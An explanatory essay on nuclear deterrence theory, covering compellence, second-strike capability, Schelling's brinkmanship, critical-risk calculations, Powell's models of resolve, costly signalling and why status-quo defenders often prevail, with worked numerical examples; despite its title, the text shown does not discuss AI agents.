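# Deterrence when both sides can retaliate: the status-quo advantage, resolve, and AI agents

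## Deterrence, second-strike capability and the problem of credible threats

Nuclear deterrence means threatening nuclear retaliation to keep another state from attacking or taking some lesser unwanted step. It was central to American and Soviet defence policy during the Cold War, and nuclear-armed states still rely on it to protect themselves from one another. A small group of American strategists, including Bernard Brodie, Albert Wohlstetter and Thomas Schelling, developed most of the theory between 1946 and the mid-1960s. They faced an unprecedented situation in which two hostile states could each destroy the other even after absorbing a surprise attack. Neither could win a war, but they would still have disputes over cities, islands and allies, and one side or the other would get its way. Schelling and several of his successors thought the advantage would often lie with the side defending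 the status quo.

### Deterring and compelling

Deterrence generally means using a threat to stop an opponent from doing something it has not yet done. Schelling, in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, noted that strategists had no settled word for the opposite kind of threat, meant to make an opponent do something, undo something or stop something already under way. He proposed "compellence".

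His example of deterrence is the Western garrison in West Berlin, a city deep inside communist East Germany. It was clear what the troops were there to resist. They had only to stay where they were, so the Soviet side would have to start any clash.

Schelling used the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 to illustrate compellence. The United States had warned the Soviet Union against putting missiles in Cuba, but it did so anyway. With the missiles in place, the next move was up to President Kennedy, who sent the navy to blockade the island. The blockade could not remove the missiles, but it threatened a clash at sea that would become harder to avoid the longer the Soviet government held out. Schelling admired the choice because it recovered some of the ease of deterrence. Once the American ships were in position, Moscow had about forty-eight hours to decide whether its own steamers would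 turn back.

Compellence is usually harder than deterrence, for reasons that have little to do with military strength. A compellent threat needs a deadline, while a deterrent threat can stand indefinitely. "Stay where you are" is also a clearer instruction than "go back", which leaves open how far. Giving in to a compellent threat is harder to disguise, too. China never had to admit that American threats kept it off Quemoy, an island close to its coast that the Chinese Nationalists held, but the Soviet Union could hardly claim that it had been about to remove its missiles from Cuba anyway. Finally, every threat needs an assurance, a credible promise that an opponent who complies will not be harmed anyway. A state that deters shows its good faith each day it holds its fire, but a state that demands a mile of ground has to persuade its opponent in advance that it will not demand a second.

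In *Grand strategy*, an explainer from a think tank that wants the United States to shed some of its alliance commitments, McCallion (2025) writes that deterrence seeks to preserve the status quo and compellence seeks to change it. The status quo here means the distribution of territory, rights or control that both sides recognise as existing before a challenge. The distinction is useful but rough. In 1962, for example, Kennedy used compellence to restore an earlier status quo. Schelling himself warned that once fighting starts and the situation becomes fluid, holding ground and retaking it can look much the same.

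### Surviving the first blow

A first strike aims to destroy an opponent's nuclear forces before the opponent can use them. A state has a second-strike capability when its forces can survive a first strike and inflict unacceptable damage in reply. If both states have this capability, neither can protect its population from the other, whichever strikes first. This condition is called mutual vulnerability or mutual assured destruction.

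Wohlstetter (1958), in *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, argued that owning the bomb was not enough to deter an attack, as many commentators in the 1950s assumed it was. He took up an example from the journalist Richard Rovere, who imagined a Soviet Union with ten thousand warheads on missiles facing an America with ten hydrogen bombs on ten obsolete bombers, and who thought a Soviet attack would still be insane. Rovere assumed that the ten bombs would reach their targets. Wohlstetter calculated that even if the bombers stood at ten separate sites, in shelters that could withstand anything outside the bomb crater, each would have something like a one-in-a-million chance of surviving the attack directed at it.

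Wohlstetter listed six hurdles for a retaliatory force. It must operate safely and affordably in peacetime, survive the attack, and receive an order to retaliate from leaders who are still able to give one. Its bombers or missiles must then reach enemy territory, get through the air defences and destroy their targets in spite of shelters and evacuation. The attacker can study all six hurdles and exploit the one where the force is weakest. Wohlstetter doubted that the American bombers of his day would do well. According to congressional hearings in 1956, they flew an average of 31 hours a month, about four per cent of the time, and that figure included aircraft without bombs. Many people believed that a third of them were in the air and ready for combat at any moment.

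This is why an arsenal's ability to survive an attack matters more than its size. Suppose one state keeps a thousand warheads at ten airfields and its rival keeps fifty on submarines that nobody can find. Ten accurate missiles could disarm the first state, but its rival could still retaliate after an attack by a thousand. Numbers still matter in Wohlstetter's analysis because they affect how much gets through, but a larger force adds little to deterrence once enough of it would survive any attack. The political scientist Kenneth Waltz went further, writing that if no state can be confident of disarming another, then "force comparisons are irrelevant". The passage appears in *Waltzing to Armageddon?*, a review of his work in The National Interest.

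Vulnerable forces also make a crisis more dangerous. RAND's early study *Defending a Strategic Force After 1960* pointed out that a vulnerable bomber fleet would make its owner and the other side equally "trigger happy", because the owner could do serious harm only by attacking first. Protecting the fleet removes much of the reason to attack quickly.

According to The Defense Post (2024), the deployment of Minuteman land-based missiles and Polaris submarine missiles from 1960 onwards soon made Wohlstetter's worst fears outdated, because these weapons, together with dispersed bombers, could survive a Soviet attack and still retaliate. The Soviet Union eventually built a survivable force of its own, although some analysts doubt that either side's forces were ever as secure as the theory requires.

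### Why anyone should believe the threat

When two mutually vulnerable states are in a dispute, each can do the other more harm than the dispute could be worth, so each would give way if it believed the other's threat. But a state that carried out its threat would suffer the same destruction in return. A leader whose threat of nuclear war is defied must therefore either concede the dispute or have the country destroyed, and any sane leader would concede. The opponent can work this out beforehand, so it has no reason to yield. Since the same reasoning applies to both sides, Powell (2003) asks in *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense* why the two arsenals do not simply cancel each other out.

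Some threats are harder to make credible than others. Schelling remarks that nobody doubts that American troops would defend California, though he had heard Frenchmen doubt that they would defend France. A country under all-out attack has little left to lose by retaliating, and the attacker would be foolish to count on its restraint. Threats to retaliate for anything less are harder to believe, and West Berlin was the standing example. Gavin recounts in *Book Review Roundtable* that Presidents Eisenhower and Kennedy both knew Western troops could not hold the city against a determined assault. Only the threat of nuclear war protected it, and an American president who carried out that threat would be giving up Washington for Berlin.

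One way to make a threat credible is to appear not quite in control of oneself. Schelling recalls an anarchist in Joseph Conrad's novel *The Secret Agent* who carries explosives and keeps his hand on the detonator. The London police leave him alone because they believe he would use it. Statesmen have tried versions of this. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev told the American diplomat Averell Harriman in 1959 that if the United States sent tanks to Berlin, Soviet rockets would fly "automatically". Kennedy announced in October 1962 that he would answer a nuclear missile fired from Cuba at any country in the Western hemisphere with a "full retaliatory response" against the Soviet Union, which was hard to reconcile with his administration's policy of proportionate response. Schelling thought such displays had some value, but that a government which has to look responsible most of the time cannot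 rely on them for its security.

The alternative is to give up the option of retreat. An army that burns the bridge behind it has to fight, and an enemy who sees this must plan accordingly. The Nationalist leader Chiang Kai-shek moved a large part of his best troops to Quemoy, where they could hardly evacuate under fire, which also committed the United States to defending the island. Western soldiers in Germany similarly served as a "trip-wire" because a Soviet attack would kill them, and the United States would then find it very hard to stay out.

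Schelling connects this tactic to the legal doctrine of "last clear chance", under which the party that had the last chance to prevent an accident bears the blame for it. He argues that when both sides dread a collision, the advantage often goes to the side that has arranged the status quo in its favour and left the other with the last chance to avoid it. A defender already in place usually has this advantage without having to arrange it.

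However, a government cannot easily convince an opponent that it has tied its hands and committed itself to national suicide, because the opponent will expect it to reconsider at the last moment. Schelling's way around this problem was brinkmanship, in which a state threatens to let a crisis continue at the risk of it getting out of hand, so no one has to choose all-out war.

### The theory of the nuclear revolution

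Walt, in *Rethinking the "Nuclear Revolution"*, credits the theory of the nuclear revolution to Brodie, Schelling, Glenn Snyder, Robert Jervis, Waltz and Stephen Van Evera. Its central claim is that a state with a secure second-strike capability can protect itself by deterrence and no longer needs to be able to defeat an invader. These writers drew further claims from this, some of which could be true even if others are false.

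The most basic consequence of mutual second-strike capability is that victory has lost its meaning. Brodie wrote in 1946 that armed forces had until then existed chiefly to win wars and must from now on exist chiefly to avert them. Jervis makes this claim precise in a 1988 article, *The Political Effects of Nuclear Weapons*. A state can win a war by ending up better off than it began or, in a weaker sense, better off than if it had made the concessions that would have avoided the fighting. Britain won the Second World War only in the weaker sense, because the war left it no better off than before but defeat by Nazi Germany would have been far worse. Jervis argues that nobody would win an all-out nuclear war in either sense. American officials did not always accept this. A secret White House memorandum of 1972 defined sufficient forces as those that would leave the United States in discernibly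 better shape than the Soviet Union after a nuclear war. Jervis objects that this comparison ignores whether the "winner" would regret having fought, which he considers the only question that matters to a statesman.

This suggests that states will be cautious, provoking a confrontation only when they have very strong reasons, because it can escalate quickly even if neither side wants it to. By Jervis's count, the superpowers had gone more than a quarter of a century without a severe crisis, which fits the prediction but does not prove that nuclear weapons were the cause. John Mueller, another political scientist, argued that memories of the world wars and the spread of modern prosperity would have kept the peace without nuclear weapons. Jervis partly agreed, but replied that a conventional war takes years to do comparable damage, so there is time to negotiate and an aggressor can hope for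 a quick win.

The claim that nuclear-armed states have less need to compete has held up worst. If a small survivable force deters as well as a large one, then arms races, missile defences and plans for fighting a nuclear war are a waste of money. In *Nuclear Myths and Political Realities*, Waltz (1990) accordingly promised security at reasonable cost, but governments have not acted on this reasoning. Nina Tannenwald, a contributor to the roundtable that Gavin introduced, lists the American pursuit of nuclear superiority under Nixon, Reagan's missile defence programme and the withdrawal in 2002 from the treaty that had limited such defences. Jervis attributed this to leaders applying pre-nuclear habits of thought. He may be right, but his explanation makes the theory an account of how states should behave rather than how they do.

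In his 1989 book *The Meaning of the Nuclear Revolution*, Jervis predicted that the defender would have an advantage, with the status quo relatively easy to maintain, and that political outcomes would not closely follow either the nuclear or the conventional balance. Because of the danger of escalation, a state with stronger local forces cannot safely use them to push an opponent out of a place the opponent cares about deeply. But he cautioned that a state that finds the status quo intolerable may challenge it against very poor odds, and may convince itself that the odds are better than they are.

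India and Pakistan show why this claim about who prevails should be kept separate from claims about how often states challenge the status quo. Tannenwald reports that some scholars see more Pakistani provocation over the disputed territory of Kashmir since Pakistan acquired nuclear weapons in 1998, while others answer that Pakistan has gained nothing by it. Both can be right, because nuclear weapons may make such challenges more common and still leave them unsuccessful. What follows tests the claim about who prevails, together with Jervis's prediction that the balance of forces does not determine the outcome.

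### Stakes and resolve

If the arsenals do not decide a dispute, Powell argues that resolve does, meaning each side's willingness to run risk in that dispute. A state will run more risk the more it values winning and the more it would suffer by conceding, and less risk the worse the disaster it fears. A side's stake is the difference in value to it between winning and conceding. Under mutual vulnerability, the disaster would be about equally bad for both sides, so a difference in resolve has to come mainly from a difference in stakes, unless one side's leaders are more willing to gamble.

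A country's stakes in a dispute can be greater than the worth of the thing in dispute. John Foster Dulles, the American Secretary of State in the 1950s, said that the United States had no vital interest in Quemoy but could not leave it under duress. Schelling thought that nearly everyone in Washington would have been relieved if an earthquake had sunk the island. But they would not abandon it to a threat, because of what China and America's allies would conclude, so Chinese pressure raised the American stakes there. The French president Charles de Gaulle took a similar view of West Berlin, which he agreed had little material value.

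McCallion thinks leaders exaggerate the danger of looking weak. He points out that the Soviet Union did not conclude from the American defeat in Vietnam that the United States would abandon West Berlin. He may well be right, but resolve depends on what leaders think they would lose by giving way, so a mistaken fear of looking weak can make them as unwilling to back down as a justified one.

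## How risk makes threats possible when both sides can retaliate

Schelling's answer to the credibility problem starts from the observation that in a crisis "the participants are not fully in control of events". Radars give false warnings, officers misread their orders, and a local commander may fire without permission. On 27 October 1962, Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American reconnaissance plane without Moscow's approval. A government that cannot convincingly threaten all-out war can still send its warships towards the other side's, put its bombers on alert or begin a small fight. Each of these steps makes it somewhat more likely that both governments will lose control of events. Schelling called this a "threat that leaves something to chance".

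Thomas Schelling pictured climbers roped together near the edge of a cliff. None of them can get his way by threatening to jump, because he would die too. But the ground slopes towards the edge and gets more slippery on the way down. One climber can step down the slope, where he might slip and pull the others over with him without anyone deciding to fall. The others may agree to his terms to make him come back.

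Chance also lets a government make a smaller threat. Dixit, McAdams and Skeath (2023) treat a threat as a rule for responding to what the opponent does. They say a careful strategist makes the smallest threat that will work, because although a successful threat doesn't have to be carried out, a threat can fail, or the threatened event can happen by accident. A government can't threaten a small nuclear war, but it can threaten a one-in-fifty chance of nuclear war, which is a much smaller threat than the certainty of it. In their numerical model of the Cuban missile crisis, the outcome came very close to the brink.

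In Schelling's account of brinkmanship, a government faces a series of terrible choices between quitting and hanging on a little longer. It may be very reluctant to raise the risk and still more reluctant to back down. Powell thinks the political scientist Richard Betts misread Schelling when, in his study of nuclear crises, he described this strategy as "risk-maximizing". The historian Marc Trachtenberg found roughly what Schelling described in the American records of October 1962. Leading officials believed that a nuclear war could start without anyone making a deliberate decision to start one. They accepted some risk of this and intentionally used that risk to limit what the Soviet government could do.

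The strategy works only if a war could really start without anyone choosing it. A contributor to a policy roundtable from RJISSF, a forum for scholars of international security, makes this point, adds that the idea of inadvertent war has enormous political influence, and recalls Trachtenberg's warning about strategists who deal in lofty abstractions. Powell concedes that Schelling offered no systematic evidence that events could get out of control in the way he described, though he thinks later research on accidents and on the command of nuclear forces has supplied much of it. If leaders could be sure of keeping control, alerts and naval manoeuvres would frighten nobody, and the two arsenals would cancel each other out.

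### Critical risk

Suppose that a government in a crisis can stand firm or concede. Let W be the value to it of prevailing, S the value of conceding and D the value of disaster, where W is the best of the three and D the worst. If the government stands firm, there is a probability r that the crisis ends in disaster, and otherwise the opponent gives way. On average, standing firm is worth (1 − r)W + rD. The government should therefore stand firm as long as

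(1 − r)W + rD ≥ S

which rearranges to

r ≤ (W − S)/(W − D).

The fraction on the right is the critical risk, the highest probability of disaster that the government will accept rather than concede. It is the government's stake divided by the gap between the best outcome and the worst.

Suppose two states each value a territory at 10, nuclear war at −90, and conceding at 0. Each has a critical risk of 10/100, or 10%. At a risk of 5%, standing firm is worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 90 = 5, which is better than conceding. At 20%, it is worth −10, which is worse. Since the two states have the same critical risk, the formula gives no reason to expect either to prevail.

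If the defender instead values the territory at 20, its critical risk rises to 20/110, or about 18%, while the challenger's stays at 10%. At a risk of 15%, the defender would still expect to gain 3.5 by standing firm, but the challenger would expect to lose 5, so only the challenger would want to back down. Doubling the defender's stake does not quite double its critical risk, because the difference between its payoffs from winning and from war also grows, from 100 to 110.

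The two states' critical risks are both probabilities, so they can be compared directly even if the states measure value in different units. Multiplying all the values a state assigns to outcomes by a thousand, or adding fifty to each, leaves its critical risk unchanged. This is useful because nobody can say whether West Berlin mattered more to Washington than to Moscow on a common scale.

But no one can observe a critical risk directly. If a historian concludes that the United States was more resolved in 1962 because the Soviet Union backed down, the claim that the more resolved side prevails is true by definition and explains nothing. A fair test requires estimating each side's stakes using evidence from before the outcome was known.

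*The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* (Ellsberg, 1960) had defined critical risk for a different decision, a government's choice between launching a surprise nuclear attack and waiting. Waiting gives the best outcome if the opponent never attacks and the worst if it does, while striking first gives an outcome in between. The critical risk is the probability of being attacked at which the government is indifferent between striking and waiting. The formula is the same as the one above, with "no war" as W, "having struck first" as S and "having been struck first" as D.

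Ellsberg wanted critical risk to be high on both sides, because a government with a high critical risk will not attack because of an ambiguous warning. He used the concept to criticise a proposal to put unprotected, slow-firing American missiles in Europe. The Soviet Union could easily destroy these missiles in a surprise attack, so they would do little to make such an attack less attractive, but they would make being struck first much worse for the Soviet Union. That would lower the Soviet critical risk, so a smaller scare would be enough to make attacking look safer. In *Conflict among Nations* (1977), Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing used critical risk to analyse bargaining in crises, where governments must choose whether to stand firm or concede.

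Powell's measure of resolve is this crisis version with costs written as positive numbers. He used it to work out what an American missile defence would do. Suppose a defence reduces the damage from a nuclear attack, so that one side in the base example values disaster at −40 instead of −90. Its critical risk doubles to 10/50, or 20%. That side will press its interests harder, and its opponent becomes more likely to back down. But because it pushes further into each crisis, events are more likely to get out of control. Powell concluded that unless the defence was extremely effective, it would probably raise the risk of a nuclear weapon striking the United States, even if American leaders understood exactly how well the defence worked.

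### Limited retaliation

In the base example, a 5% chance of disaster lowers the value of winning by 5. A state could instead inflict a loss of about that size outright, by destroying a single base or town, and threaten to do it again. Its opponent would still have nearly everything left to lose, which gives it a reason to settle and to keep its own reply small. This strategy, limited retaliation, was the other main answer to the credibility problem. Klaus Knorr and Thornton Read edited a book on it in 1962, but it has received much less attention than brinkmanship.

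Brinkmanship threats work because leaders have incomplete control, so nuclear weapons might be used without anyone choosing to use them. Limited retaliation requires a leader to choose to use them, and the threat works only if both governments have enough control to stop. An opponent might easily doubt that they would stop, and might answer one destroyed town by destroying two. Any limited strike would also raise the risk of all-out war, so in practice a government trying limited retaliation would be practising brinkmanship as well.

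*Nuclear Deterrence and the Strategy of Limited Retaliation* (Powell, 1989) models limited retaliation as a series of moves between two states that are unsure of each other. In the model, states prefer less destructive options. They also gain from being able to attack the opponent's weapons, even when such attacks cannot reduce the total damage the opponent could do in return. The strategy makes threats easier to believe, but having small options may also make a nuclear exchange more likely, presumably because leaders are more willing to use them.

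### Crises in which neither side knows the other's resolve

The critical-risk formula assumes that the opponent will back down unless disaster comes first. A real government does not know whether its opponent will back down, because it does not know the opponent's resolve. In his 2003 article, Powell built this uncertainty into a model of brinkmanship.

At the start of a crisis, each state knows its own resolve but has only a rough idea of the other's. The risk that the crisis will get out of control rises the longer it lasts, so each state's decision about how long to hold on is also a decision about how much risk to bear. If the challenger will let the risk reach 4% and the defender will let it reach 7%, the challenger quits at 4% and the defender gets its way. Both will have run a 4% risk of disaster, and in some crises the disaster will happen before either side quits.

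Powell compares this to an unusual kind of auction. The states bid the amount of risk they are willing to run, and the higher bidder wins. In an ordinary auction only the winner pays, but here both states run the same risk, equal to the lower bid, because the crisis ends when the lower bidder drops out.

This is why crises would rarely arise if resolve were known. Suppose both states know that the defender's critical risk is 18% and the challenger's is 10%. The defender can always push further, so the challenger does better not to start a crisis than to start one and concede after running some risk of war. This holds even if the states don't know the exact figures, as long as both know which of them is more resolved. Powell expects, for example, that the United States will generally not try to overthrow the government of a small nuclear-armed state, because that government would clearly run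 more risk to survive than the United States would run to remove it.

A rational state can start a crisis that it goes on to lose if it is unsure how resolved its opponent is. Suppose the challenger, with its critical risk of 10%, knows that the defender values the territory at either 5 or 20 but does not know which. A defender that values it at 5 has a critical risk of 5/95, or a little over 5%. The challenger could push the risk just past that level and quit if the defender was still holding on. If the defender is the less resolved kind, the challenger wins the territory after running a 5% risk of war, for an average gain of about 4.7. If the defender is the more resolved kind, which will accept a risk of up to 18%, the challenger runs the same risk without winning the territory, for an average loss of about 4.7. So a challenge makes sense whenever the challenger thinks the defender is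 more likely than not to be the less resolved kind, even though it may turn out to be the other. This example is simpler than Powell's model, in which the defender may quit well before its limit.

As the crisis continues and neither state quits, each learns that the other is more resolved than it had thought. Each has to weigh the chance that the other is about to quit against the chance of disaster in the next hour. This makes states much more cautious than their critical risks suggest. Powell worked through a case where each state thinks it equally likely that the other's resolve is above or below 10%. A state whose own resolve is 10% runs a risk of only about 1.5%. It would accept 10% if that were sure to bring victory, but running a little more risk only slightly raises the chance that the opponent will quit.

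The danger is greatest when it is hardest to tell which side is more resolved. If a state is confident that its opponent is weak, or the opponent is confident that it is outmatched, one of them gives way early and the risk stays low. When neither is confident, each may think it is the more resolved, and both hold on. The economist Barry Nalebuff showed in 1986 that if the risk builds up faster, states quit sooner and run the same risk overall.

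In Powell's model, a reputation for toughness can make up for some lack of resolve, so the less resolved side can win. A state bids more the more resolved it is, but it also bids more if its opponent thinks it is tough and less if it thinks its opponent is tough. For example, a challenger with a critical risk of 10% can beat a defender with one of 18% if the defender wrongly takes the challenger for a fanatic and gives up at 1%.

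Powell's earlier models, in which states take turns to escalate, gave even less support to the idea that resolve decides crises. In 1987 he found that the less resolved state sometimes prevails, and that some states are more likely to escalate when their opponent is more resolved. The following year he called it misleading to describe brinkmanship as a contest of resolve, because in his model greater resolve could make a state less likely to prevail. He also found two reasons to doubt that the status quo would be stable. Reducing misperception could make a crisis more dangerous, and giving a potential challenger a greater stake in the status quo would not necessarily make it less likely to challenge it.

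These results come from particular models, and by 2003 Powell himself was calling brinkmanship "fundamentally a contest of resolve". The difference arises partly because states in the 2003 model choose only when to stop and cannot change how fast the risk grows. Powell says he made this simplification because the mathematics would otherwise become enormously more complicated. Across the models, a difference in resolve helps a state most when its opponent knows about it.

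This affects how much the history of crises can show about the status-quo advantage. If a defender is clearly more resolved, the challenger doesn't start a crisis. Most of the crises that did happen were ones where the balance of resolve was unclear or somebody misjudged it. A defender that won only half of those might still have deterred many other challenges that nobody recorded. But this argument can be used to explain away too many defeats, because anyone can claim that any number of other challenges were deterred.

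The model is also not specific to superpowers. Powell says that for it to apply, both sides must see some outcome as worse than conceding, and what they do to get their way must raise the risk of that outcome. The outcome does not have to be the destruction of a country. Powell cites an estimate that a fairly small nuclear weapon dropped on a sparsely populated city would kill 40,000 people and injure another 40,000. For most governments, that would be far worse than conceding in a distant dispute.

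### Why cheap statements reveal little

If uncertainty about resolve causes crises, governments still cannot avoid them just by telling each other how resolved they are, because a government with little resolve would like its opponent to think it has a lot. Announcing that an island is a vital interest requires no sacrifice, so a government that would fight for the island and a government that would give it up at the first alarm can make the same announcement. The opponent therefore learns almost nothing from it. A signal is informative only if a less resolved government would be unwilling to send it.

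James Fearon, an American political scientist, distinguished two kinds of costly signal in a 1997 article, *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*. A government sinks costs when it pays up front for something, such as a mobilisation, and cannot recover the money whatever happens. It ties its hands when it arranges to suffer a penalty if it backs down. The usual example is a leader who makes a public promise and would lose voters' respect by breaking it. Ellsberg had described something similar in a 1959 lecture in Boston, later published as *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (Ellsberg, 1968). He argued that a party can make its threat more plausible by putting up a forfeit that it will lose if it does not carry out the threat.

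The critical-risk formula shows how differently Fearon's two signals work. Suppose again that a state values a territory at 10. It can either spend 2 on a deployment or make a promise that it would lose 5 by breaking.

| What the state does | Prevail (W) | Concede (S) | Disaster (D) | Critical risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sends no signal | 10 | 0 | −90 | 10/100 = 10% |
| Sinks a cost of 2 | 8 | −2 | −92 | 10/100 = 10% |
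| Ties its hands with a penalty of 5 | 10 | −5 | −90 | 15/100 = 15% |

Spending the 2 doesn't change the state's resolve, because the 2 is gone whether the state wins, concedes or goes to war. But a state that valued the territory at only 1 would not have spent 2 to keep it, so the opponent can now rule out that valuation. The promise does increase the state's resolve, because it makes conceding worse.

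Fearon found that leaders in his model generally do better by tying their hands, even though this creates a greater risk of war. The table suggests why the risk is greater. If both leaders make the promise, both have a critical risk of 15%, so neither gains an advantage and both are less willing to back down. Fearon also acknowledged as a puzzle that leaders in the model never bluff, although real leaders do and some get away with it. In the model, an opponent expects a serious government to send the strongest signal it can, and so takes anything less as a sign of weakness.

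A state can also signal resolve by letting a crisis continue, because doing so exposes it to risk. A state that has not backed down by the time the risk reaches 3% has shown that it was willing to accept that risk, which it could not have shown with a speech. Governments may find it hard to settle a crisis on its first day, even if both would accept the terms they eventually reach, partly because neither has yet done anything that a less resolved government would not do.

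### The objection from perfect deterrence theory

In *Perfect Deterrence* (2000), Frank Zagare and Marc Kilgour argue that the classical theory of Schelling and his successors contradicts itself. Classical theorists accept that no rational government would choose nuclear war, yet they credit the threat of nuclear war with keeping the peace. Zagare and Kilgour argue that a rational opponent should ignore such a threat.

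Perfect deterrence theory takes its name from perfect equilibrium, a stricter standard from game theory. Under this standard, a threat is credible only if the government would want to carry it out when the time came. The theory therefore drops the assumption that every state always prefers conceding to fighting. A state may prefer to fight when attacked on its own soil but to concede a distant island. In this theory, whether deterrence works depends largely on how likely each side thinks the other is to prefer fighting, and on how satisfied the potential challenger is with the status quo. Making war more terrible helps only up to a point, after which bigger arsenals add nothing.

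The objection works against a simple threat to retaliate massively over a minor dispute. It is much weaker against brinkmanship, because there no state has to choose war over conceding. In the base example, a state facing a 5% risk gets 0 if it concedes and an average of 5 if it stands firm, so it is rational to stand firm. This remains true at each stage until the risk becomes too high, when it is rational to quit and the state does so. Powell's models also meet a standard of the kind that Zagare and Kilgour demand, since in equilibrium each state does what is best for it at every point, given what it believes.

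But this reply leaves open how a crisis could end in an all-out attack if no rational leader would ever order one. Ellsberg offered one explanation. A government that would never start a war in calm times may come to think in a crisis that its opponent is about to strike. If it thinks the probability of a strike is higher than what Ellsberg called its critical risk, striking first becomes rational. This could happen between two states with vulnerable forces. However, as the opponent's retaliatory force becomes more secure, striking first becomes hardly better than being struck, and the critical risk rises towards 100%. A government would then prefer to wait even if it felt sure that an attack was coming.

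So the secure forces that create the credibility problem also remove the most rational way for a crisis to become an all-out war. That leaves false alarms, unauthorised launches, confusion during a conventional battle and leaders who panic. These dangers are real, but nobody knows how large they are, and governments work hard to reduce them. The more they succeed, the less an opponent has to fear from a long crisis, and the less a government can gain by threatening to prolong one.

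## Why the side defending the status quo is often more resolved

The critical-risk formula has no term for who already holds the territory. In the base example, two states each value the territory at 10, conceding at 0 and war at −90, so each will accept up to a 10% risk of war, even though only one of them has troops there. If defenders do usually outlast challengers, then holding something must change either the payoffs or which side has to act.

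In *Why Nuclear Superiority Doesn't Matter*, Jervis argued against American officials who wanted forces able to fight at every level short of all-out war. He thought that the balance of resolve would settle a crisis and that extra weapons could not make up for a lack of resolve. To some people, the American withdrawal from Vietnam suggested that the United States lacked resolve. Jervis answered that resolve depends on how much a country wants to prevail on the issue at hand and is not a trait it carries from one dispute to the next. In most disputes decided by resolve, he argued, the state defending the status quo has the advantage because it "usually values the issue or territory at stake more than its opponent does". A state can also more easily persuade an opponent that it will fight to keep what it has than that it will fight to expand. He concluded that a world in which resolve matters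 so much might suit the United States quite well.

The status-quo advantage depends on how much the defender wants to prevail and on what the challenger believes about this. The belief matters at least as much, since in Powell's models a difference in resolve helps a state most when its opponent knows about it. Possession helps establish that belief because everyone can see it.

Jervis's explanation in this passage is that the defender often has more at stake. Strategists also argue that people mind losing things more than they enjoy gaining them, that the challenger has to make the dangerous move, and that giving in to a demand is more damaging than quietly dropping one. These explanations depend on different conditions, and a dispute can meet one condition while failing another, though the explanations are often presented as a single argument.

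### Stakes

A side with more at stake has a higher critical risk, but this does not explain why the side defending the status quo so often has more at stake.

The side defending the status quo is often more resolved partly because it already uses what it is defending. A government that holds a province has citizens living there, roads and bases built around it, and plans that assume it will still hold the province next year. The challenger has managed without it. States have also had many chances to acquire the things they wanted most, so what a state still lacks probably tends to be something it wanted less. This second argument works poorly for a state that has only recently become strong, because what it lacks may be what it always wanted but could not take.

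If third parties also regard a state as defending what is rightfully its own, its allies are more likely to help, and its leaders will find it harder to explain a retreat at home. This is probably part of why, in Schelling's example, nobody doubted that American troops would defend California.

However, opponents can respect a state's stake in a position without approving of the position. When Soviet forces put down the Hungarian uprising in 1956, Western governments stayed out, although Schelling thought they might have had a legitimate quarrel with Moscow over Hungary's status. In his view, they held back because the Soviet Union was strong enough, and likely enough to react, that Hungary did not seem worth the risk, not because they expected to suffer more than the Soviet Union in a war. Western leaders could see how much Moscow cared about keeping Hungary, and this deterred them whatever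 they thought of its right to do so.

The stakes argument is therefore a generalisation about who tends to care more, and it gives the status quo no weight of its own. If a challenger cares more than the defender, the same reasoning predicts that the challenger will prevail. This creates some difficulty for Jervis's reassuring conclusion about the United States, because much of what the United States was defending belonged to other countries. West Germans plainly had more at stake in West Germany than Russians did, but it doesn't follow that Americans also had more at stake than Russians. American leaders could take on the burden of raising their own stake by committing troops and reputation, as they did in Berlin, but they had to do so deliberately because defending the status quo did not automatically give them that stake.

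Jervis himself gave a serious counterexample, Japan's attack on the United States in 1941. Japan's leaders knew they could not win an all-out war, but they believed that the alternative to war was the loss of Japan's "very existence". They also expected the Americans to concede dominance in East Asia rather than fight a long and destructive war over it. American officials, in turn, did not realise how strongly motivated the Japanese were, so each side misjudged the other's stakes. Jervis thought that nuclear weapons should make a state in Japan's position more cautious, because the penalty for such a mistake is so much greater, but he did not claim that they removed the danger.

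### Loss aversion

Even when the territory is worth the same to both sides, the defender might have an advantage if people weigh a loss more heavily than a gain of the same size. This tendency, called loss aversion, is a central part of prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed in 1979 to describe how people choose between risky options. Prospect theory assumes that people care about changes from a reference point, often what they have now, whereas the older theory of expected utility assumes that they care about where they end up.

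Levy's *Prospect Theory, Rational Choice, and International Relations* reviews experiments showing that people rarely accept a 50-50 bet to win or lose the same sum. They also tend to ask about twice as much to sell something they own as they would pay to buy it, a gap known as the endowment effect.

Attitudes to risk also change with the reference point. *Prospect Theory in International Relations*, an article in Inquiries Journal, cites an experiment from Levy's earlier work in which 80% of respondents preferred a certain $3,000 to an 80% chance of $4,000. When the sums were losses, 92% preferred an 80% chance of losing $4,000 to a certain loss of $3,000. The gamble averages a gain or loss of $3,200, so most respondents chose the option with the worse average outcome in both cases.

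To apply this to the base example, we have to count each side's outcomes from what it holds at the start. The defender starts with the territory, so nothing changes if it prevails. If it concedes, it loses 10, and if war comes, it falls from 10 to −90, a loss of 100. If losses count double, conceding becomes −20 and war becomes −200, so the defender's critical risk is 20/200, or 10%, the same as before. The doubling cancels out because conceding and war are both losses for the defender.

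The challenger starts without the territory. It gains 10 if it prevails, neither gains nor loses if it concedes, and loses 90 if there is a war. The loss counts double, as 180, so the challenger's critical risk is 10/(10 + 180), or about 5%. To match the defender's critical risk, it would have to value the territory at 20, twice as much as the defender does.

Kahneman and Tversky published a revised theory in 1992 that could handle gambles with any number of outcomes, as Simply Psychology's *Prospect Theory* explains. Their estimates from that year make the example more realistic. Each gain or loss is raised to the power 0.88, and losses are then multiplied by 2.25. The exponent reflects how people become less sensitive as amounts grow. A loss of 100 feels only about 7.6 times as bad as a loss of 10, which makes a defender more willing to gamble on keeping everything. The defender's critical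 risk rises to about 13%. For the challenger, winning is worth about 7.6 and war about −118, so its critical risk is about 6%.

| How each side values the outcomes | Defender's critical risk | Challenger's critical risk |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility, equal stakes | 10/100 = 10% | 10/100 = 10% |
| Losses count double | 20/200 = 10% | 10/190, about 5% |
| Exponent of 0.88, no extra weight on losses | about 13% | about 13% |
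| Exponent of 0.88, losses weighted by 2.25 | about 13% | about 6% |

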